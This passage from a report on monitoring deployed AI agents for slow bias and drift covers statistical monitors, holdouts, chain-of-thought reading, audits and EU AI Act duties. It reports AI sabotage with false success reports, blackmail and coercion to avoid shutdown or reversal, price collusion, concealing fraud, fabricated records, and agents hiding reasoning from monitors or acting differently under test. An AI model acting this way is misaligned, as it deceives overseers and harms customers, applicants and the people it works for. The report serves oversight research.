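One test actually replaced the judge, switching from one Gemini model to another. With 200 fixed answers and one regrading for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the chatbot data and never attributed it to the agent. However, the new judge was more lenient and the main monitor could detect only falling grades, so it was unlikely to attribute the change to the agent. A harsher grading prompt was a better test, and the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. Too little regrading makes the method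 unreliable. With 50 fixed answers and one regrading for every 20 items, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge to the agent.

### What to measure

The best measure depends on the agent's job, and the measure that is easiest to collect may hide the problem.

| Agent | What to chart | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Margin over cost, and price relative to a fixed list | Slow overcharging or undercharging |
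| Pricing | Discounts, refunds and credits as one total | Generosity that moves from one form to another |
| Hiring | Selection rates by group, for each job, each stage and the whole process | Gaps that averages hide or that build up across stages |
| Hiring | Scores for a fixed set of résumés that differ only in the name | A change in the software rather than in the applicants |
| Ordering | Orders minus sales, added up over time | A steady tendency to order too much or too little |
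| Ordering | Variance of orders divided by variance of sales | Swings that grow along the supply chain |
| Ordering | Each supplier's share of orders, and how often the first offer wins | Skewed choice of suppliers |

Profit alone is a poor measure of a pricing agent's behaviour because tacit collusion also raises profit. If margins rise while costs and demand stay flat, the owner has reason to check how the agent responds to competitors. A regulator with data on several sellers' costs and demand could estimate the collusion index.

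Monitoring an ordering agent requires measures of both bias and variation, because swings in its orders can cancel out in the running total, and a measure of variation does not detect a steady excess.

### Randomised holdouts

A shop owner who has charged $3 for a year knows how many people buy at that price but not how many would buy at $2.50. The owner can find out by running a randomised holdout, which means applying a different rule to a small random share of cases and comparing the results.

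A holdout run by a frozen earlier version of the agent also eases the conflict between fixed and moving baselines, because both versions face the same season and economy. If sales fall under both, demand has probably changed, but if they fall only under the current agent, the agent is the likely cause. The frozen version must not learn from the current agent's results, or the two may drift together.

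Holdouts need plenty of data as well. Suppose a shop has 10,000 customers a month and serves a random 5% of them under the old pricing rule. If profit per customer has a standard deviation of $5, one month of data gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 64 cents per customer. A year of data would lower that to about 19 cents.

An employer can interview a random sample of the applicants its hiring software rejected. If it interviews 50 out of 1,000 and finds five worth hiring, its best estimate is that the software rejected about 100 good candidates. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 220, but the employer still learns far more about mistaken rejections than it could from the people it accepted. The extra interviews take time but don't deprive applicants of anything, whereas rejecting some successful applicants at random would be hard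 to justify.

A holdout is less informative about tacit collusion. If one seller charges a random tenth of its customers a lower price, it learns how those customers respond while its competitors still charge high prices, but not what everyone would charge if no agent were holding prices up. Customers may also resent random prices, so a shop could vary them by day or branch instead.

### Has the model changed?

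Companies that rent a model over the internet may not know when the provider changes it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 live services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 services, and none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked.

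No provider confirmed a particular change, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Hourly checks of this kind would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Only 23% of the services that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned the probabilities these checks need. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's text. It looks for inputs on which the model is almost evenly split between replies, because even a small change to the model can then change which reply it gives.

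The hourly checks are good at finding sudden changes, but because they compare each day of data with the day before, they could miss a long series of tiny updates. A detected change is a good reason to rerun the saved cases, but it doesn't show whether the agent's prices or selections have become worse.

### Tests on language-model agents

Most detectors for agents look for a failure within a single run. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) collected 2,823 runs, many with deliberately added faults such as endless loops or a switch to another goal. Its main monitor learns from healthy runs what the next step usually looks like, then uses a CUSUM to add up how far each step departs from that prediction. Dubey compared this monitor with fixed checks that recalculate the agent's totals and confirm that it used every required tool. The table also includes language-model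 judges from Dubey's work and from *SafetyDrift* (2026), which tried to detect agents' safety violations.

| Monitor | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Learned monitor with CUSUM (Dubey) | 54% | 17% |
| Check of totals (Dubey) | 60% | 0% |
| Checks of totals and required tools (Dubey) | 96% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge (Dubey) | 55% | 5% |
| Language-model judge (*SafetyDrift*) | 53% | 38% |
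| The same judge with three steps of context (*SafetyDrift*) | 58% | 47% |

Only the first three rows come from the same set of runs, so the others are not directly comparable. False-alarm rates matter a great deal when failures are rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, the learned monitor would catch about five of them and flag about 170 healthy runs. The fixed checks flagged none of 63 healthy runs, and none of 64 in a later test. This is a strong result, but it is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2%.

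Fixed checks work only where a rule defines the right answer. An arithmetic check can catch an agent that adds up a bill incorrectly, but it will miss an unnecessary 5% discount. The learned monitor has a similar limit. Dubey notes that it cannot detect a wrong number that looks plausible.

The learned monitor also did badly with slow change. It caught between 66% and 86% of sudden goal changes in four of the five sets of runs that included them. But every monitor that looked for surprising steps missed slow goal drift, because each step closely resembled the one before. A measure of consistency across the whole run could detect slow drift, but only weakly. Gemini, used as a judge, caught all 21 cases of goal drift in its test but only 18% of cases in which corrupted information reached the agent, so a judge and a statistical monitor may work best together.

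Changing the model can make a learned monitor useless. When Dubey set one up on a Qwen model and moved it to a Llama model doing the same tasks, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and was barely better than guessing. Recalibrating it on the Llama model made it work well again. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that after a real change, people may have to suspend a monitor's old calibration and rebuild it.

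The detectors most relevant to slow drift have the least supporting evidence. Rath tested the stability index only in simulation, and Hafez and colleagues say they have not evaluated false alarms or detection delays for their measures. Even the tests on real models mostly cover single runs or short streams of data, so they cannot show how well a detector would find a bias that grows over months of live use.

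### Bias that was there from the start

Monitoring detects departures from a baseline, so it cannot detect a bias that the baseline already contains. If an agent undercharges by 3% in its first month and the owner uses that month as the baseline, the undercharging can continue for years without setting off an alarm. Correcting the prices will set one off, because the correct prices depart from the baseline.

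A very short baseline can also make an agent's normal error rate look like drift later. Rath's index uses an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline. If people need to correct the agent in 10% of interactions, there is a 12% chance that the first 20 will include no corrections.

The index also signals drift only when its combined score stays below 0.75. One of its 12 measures, the rate of human corrections, accounts for a fifteenth of that score. If that measure fell from its best value to its worst while the others stayed perfect, the score would drop only from 1 to 0.93. An owner who watches only the combined score could miss a serious problem in one part of the agent's behaviour.

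Recalibrating the monitor after an update can build a new bias into the baseline. If the new model favours one group of applicants by 3 points and the employer sets the baseline from the model's first month, the monitor will not flag that gap. The employer can reduce this risk by keeping the old baseline and comparing the two models on the same saved applications. But if the old model had the same bias, this comparison will not reveal it. Somebody then has to judge the decisions against a standard from outside the agent's own record, such as the cost of the goods or the applicants' later work.

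## Audits, simulated trials and reading an agent's reasoning

A statistical monitor can show that an agent's prices or selections have shifted, but it rarely shows why. To find the cause, investigators can run the agent in a simulated business, read the reasoning it writes before it acts, or bring in an outside auditor.

### What a simulated trial can isolate

In a simulation, the tester decides what customers will pay and which applicants would do the job well, and so can measure an agent's bias directly. Live pricing and hiring usually lack such a benchmark. The tester can also repeat a run with a single change. If a pricing agent's discounts grow over a simulated year, for example, the tester could give a second copy the same customers but delete its notes every night. If the copy's discounts stay level, the feedback loop probably depended on the notes.

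Short trials can mislead, because in the early rounds a gap that will level off looks much like one that will keep growing. Small trials can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 1,000, a tester must test about 3,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system as the company will use it, starting with a few agents and a limited set of actions. Testers can then add faults deliberately, such as a sub-agent that stops answering or two tools that contradict each other, and see whether the error spreads. When a company doesn't know which agents its own will meet, it can build a range of stand-ins, but the result depends on how well they match the real ones. Testing mixed groups matters because some failures occur only when agents interact. Reid and colleagues cite simulations of shared fisheries and pastures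 in which language models usually depleted the resource quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available.

Testers should also change the rules partway through a run. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises a purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A trial with a constant limit would not reveal this fault.

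No trial can cover every way a group of agents might behave. Ten agents can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, and the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. Current methods therefore rely on simplified simulations, which Reid and colleagues say leave a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens in live use.

### Do the results carry over to live use?

In 2025, researchers reported simulations in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a later real-world case of coercion. After a volunteer rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted to the software library matplotlib, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The simulations had identified a real kind of behaviour, but one case does not show how often it happens.

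Simulated trials can miss problems that appear in more realistic conditions. Agents running simulated shops withheld refunds, while those running live shops gave too much away. In simulated hiring, short prompts missed bias that appeared with more realistic prompts.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Lynch and colleagues examined this in a simulated AI laboratory, where each model worked as a research agent on an experiment it had objected to. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs, for example by replacing a data file with zeros and reporting that everything had gone well. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in one run, and the other ten models never did.

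Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, more often than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. The difference is far too small to show that suspicion changed its behaviour, but the seven runs count against the idea that a model which suspects a test will always behave better. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has.

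The rates poorly predict how models behave in deployment, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and refined this one mainly against two models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A low rate for another model may only mean that nobody found a scenario in which it fails.

Testers can check whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested by giving it the same task with different prompts, such as ones saying that the task is an evaluation, that it is live, or that nobody is monitoring. If the agent's behaviour changes, its ordinary test results are suspect. Unchanged behaviour is inconclusive, because the agent may have disbelieved all three statements. Test recognition is probably less of a problem for a habit such as favouring the first offer, because an agent can't deliberately hide a habit it hasn't identified.

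### Honest reasoning and high prices

Many language models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. If an agent writes that it is keeping its price high because its rival will follow, an investigator has evidence that price data alone cannot provide. But the text may leave out what drove the decision. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested how the accuracy of this reasoning relates to high prices.

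They used the same demand formula as Lee's four-model study, but with two or three sellers that all ran on the same model. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint-monopoly price is 1.92. With three, the prices are 1.37 and 2.00. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The agents saw their own and their rivals' last prices and their own total profit, and had to reason step by step before choosing a price. Half the prompts included a reminder that a lower price may increase sales. Nine models played the two-seller game and eight played the three-seller game, with six to ten runs per model in each.

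Lee and Park distinguish two senses in which reasoning can be faithful. One, structural faithfulness, is whether the agent correctly describes which variables affect which. A second language model listed the causal claims in the agent's reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects my sales", and kept those that appeared in at least five rounds. Statistical tests then identified which variables helped predict one another. The overlap is the number of links found in both the reasoning and the data, divided by the number found in either, so if each contains two links and they share one, the overlap is one out of three. The score combines this overlap with the proportion of shared links that run in the same direction, and a perfect match scores 1.

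Intent faithfulness measures whether the agent's stated attitude matches its conduct. Lee and Park used keywords to label the reasoning in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They gave each price the same labels: competitive if it was below the rival's last price, cooperative if above and neutral if close to it. The intent gap is 0 if each label has the same share in the reasoning as in the prices, and 1 if the reasoning and prices have no label in common. It compares totals over the whole run, so an agent's reasoning and price could have different labels in every round and the gap could still be 0.

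| Model | Collusion index, two sellers | Collusion index, three sellers | Structural score, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
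| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and expressed its cooperative attitude openly, but its structural faithfulness score was among the lowest. GPT-5 had the highest structural faithfulness score and still kept profits above the competitive level. Across the nine models, the correlation between collusion and structural faithfulness was −0.30, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

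The two-seller collusion scores are probably too high. The index cannot exceed 1, yet Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.04 with one of the prompts. Lee and Park's appendix gives the competitive and joint-monopoly profits as 0.183 and 0.316, but their demand formula gives 0.223 and 0.337. If they scored the runs with the appendix's figures, the corrected scores are about 0.79 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.30 for GPT-5, 0.08 for Haiku 4.5 and −0.14 for Mistral 7B. The main contrast, between Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, would remain, but Haiku 4.5 would have barely colluded.

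The three-seller game had its own structural score, based on whether each agent mentioned its rivals and whether past prices helped predict theirs. GPT-5 again scored highest, at 0.59. These scores are hard to trust because in one GPT-5 run, the reasoning and the prices matched on all six possible links, which should score 1, but the published score is 0.68.

An agent can explain its pricing honestly and still charge a high price. "If I cut my price, my rival will follow and we will both earn less" may accurately describe both the market and the agent's motive, but the customer pays the high price whether or not the explanation is honest. A structural score is even less useful for detecting collusion, since an agent that correctly describes how prices affect sales can use that knowledge to compete or to collude.

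Lee and Park conclude that reading agents' reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion, and their results support this. In their subtitle, they make the stronger claim that such monitoring cannot detect collusion, but they did not test this. They compared faithfulness scores with profits and never asked a monitor to identify the colluding agents. They also note that a regulator could recognise coordination from the Claude models' reasoning. The regulator would still need a reason to look, and price data to know whether the coordination had raised prices.

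They suggest that auditors also test whether prices stay above the competitive level, though this requires data on the whole market and may not identify the agent responsible. Auditors could also ask an agent what it would do if a competitor cut its price, and check whether the answer fits its earlier reasoning. But an agent that recognises the question as a test might adapt its answer.

### What reading the reasoning has revealed

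In the simulated laboratory, Gemini's written reasoning revealed an intervention that its report concealed. Before replacing the file, Gemini wrote, "The key, then, is to intervene subtly," but its summary for the team described a routine, successful run. The reasoning of the OpenAI agents that broke into another company also helped explain why some of them carried on.

A different simulation by Lynch and colleagues shows that someone who reads only an agent's reasoning can miss a harmful action. GPT-5.5 was working on the laptop of a company founder who was closing his business. He asked it to remove a line he called outdated, which recorded a $35,000 payment to himself. GPT-5.5 replaced the line with a general entry and never wrote that it was helping to hide fraud. A monitor that searched its reasoning for bad intentions would have found none, but comparing the two versions of the file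 would have revealed the change.

Slow bias is closer to the second case. An agent that undercharges by 1% may give a sensible explanation for every price. Its reasoning can still show the cause, for example if it keeps citing its own past discounts to justify new ones. A reader who counted such references over several months might find a feedback loop before the discounts looked excessive, although these experiments did not test that.

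Lee and Park cite research in which reasoning models that used inserted hints acknowledged doing so less than 20% of the time, so a reason's absence from the text is weak evidence that the agent didn't act on it. A second model that reads the reasoning may also share the agent's mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

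Monitoring can also make an agent's written reasoning less reliable as evidence if developers train the agent to avoid reasoning that the monitor flags. The agent may learn to leave out the incriminating text but keep the behaviour. Reid and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep monitors' scores out of training. They still regard reading the reasoning as one of the best tools available, partly because some tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing out the steps.

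### Outside audits and missing incidents

An outside auditor who can use a model can test it in a simulated business. But the cause of a bias may be in the prompt, notes or data feeds of one deployment, which the auditor can examine only if the owner grants access. The pymetrics study, for example, depended on access to four years of records. New York City requires audits of hiring software to report selection rates, which can show a gap between groups but not its cause.

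Even full access is of little use without good records. Reid and colleagues advise companies to log each agent's actions, messages and intermediate results, and to give every copy of an agent its own identity. When agents from two companies deal with each other, each company usually has records of only its own side. A shared log with entries signed by both companies would help, though a signature shows only that a company vouches for its record, which could still be false.

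Outside testers find serious problems. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, caught Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressuring a real software maintainer during a test of its hacking ability. Developers publish much less about groups of agents. In August 2026, Anderson found that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in the system cards that developers publish with their models, apart from some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

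Public incident databases mostly record harm that has already become public, and companies have little reason to volunteer embarrassing failures. Reid and colleagues note that the best-known cases are dramatic, such as the agent that deleted an inbox and the coding agent that deleted a company's live database, and say they know of no collection of the subtler failures that companies find internally.

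Reporting rules are also poorly suited to slow harm. According to the law firm CMS, Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. Discriminatory hiring could qualify, because the Act counts breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights as serious incidents. But a two-point gap between groups of applicants, unlike a deleted database, has no specific date or obvious cause. An employer may need years of data to detect it, and the 15-day limit doesn't start until the provider is aware of the incident.

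### Legal duties in the European Union

The AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. All high-risk systems must also perform consistently throughout their lifecycle.

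These duties apply to hiring software, which is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but not to ordinary shop pricing or stock ordering. It is unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" if its model never changes but it reads its own notes, even though notes can carry a bias from one day to the next.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty and the reporting duty in Article 73 took effect. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk but not these two duties, so the duties probably have little practical effect yet.

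According to Holistic AI's *Article 113* page, the classification rules and the duties in Article 15 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review confirms that employment is in the first group, whose original date was 2 August 2026. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and national systems for assessing compliance.

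The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans in September 2027 (FPF, *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The deadline is 2 September, and the guidance must include a voluntary template (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Providers of hiring software will then have three months to adapt their plans. Whether the plans catch slow bias will depend on details such as the choice of baseline.

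The amendment also makes it easier for employers to compare selection rates by ethnic group. This comparison requires data on ethnicity, which EU law protects strictly. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, use such data to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to the organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, where strictly necessary.

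### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

Once an owner finds a harmful bias, pausing the agent stops the harm from growing. The pause has to reach any sub-agents the agent has started, since these can keep running after it stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal down the chain and giving every agent a time limit in case the signal fails. The owner should also copy the agent's notes and logs before changing anything, because they may be the only record of who was affected.

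Rolling back an agent to an earlier version works well after a sudden fault with a known date. If an agent's excess discount has grown by 0.1 percentage points a week for a year, restoring the version from four weeks ago removes only 0.4 of the 5.2 points. A rollback also does not undo the agent's past actions. Once an order has gone to another company, the buyer needs that company's cooperation, a contract clause or a court to reverse it. A waiting period before deals become final gives people time to catch an obvious mistake, but few companies could wait long enough for a slow bias to show.

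Clearing memory removes false or harmful records that an agent would otherwise keep using. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file whose name made the list look real. Four agents then spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Correcting the agents in conversation was not enough while the file and their memories remained.

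Agents may recreate a deleted record if they still have a reason to. Anderson reports that OpenAI cleared its agents' hidden message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents later set it up again.

Retraining can remove a tendency from the model itself. Anderson reports that the lies and cartels in Vending-Bench Arena disappeared with Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic dropped the training it blamed for them. But Andon Labs still found some price fixing by that model, so the removal seems to have been incomplete.

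None of these measures undoes the accumulated effect. Suppose a shop sells $10,000 of goods a week. Each week, its agent retains 90% of the previous week's excess discount, and a misleading instruction adds 0.5 percentage points. After 52 weeks, the excess is almost 5 points and the shop has lost about $21,500. If the owner then corrects the instruction but leaves the old discounts in the agent's memory, the excess costs another $4,500 or so as it fades. Clearing the memory as well prevents that further loss, but the shop is unlikely to recover the $21,500 from its customers.

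A shop with good sales records can work out what it owes each customer it overcharged, but hiring errors are harder to put right. Suppose software passes 50% of one group of applicants and 48% of an equally qualified group of 1,000. It has wrongly rejected about 20 people from the second group, but the totals don't show which of the 520 rejected applicants they are. Each of the 520 has only about a 4% chance of being one of them, so few could prove a personal loss. The employer could screen all 520 again with corrected software, but it may have filled the jobs by then.
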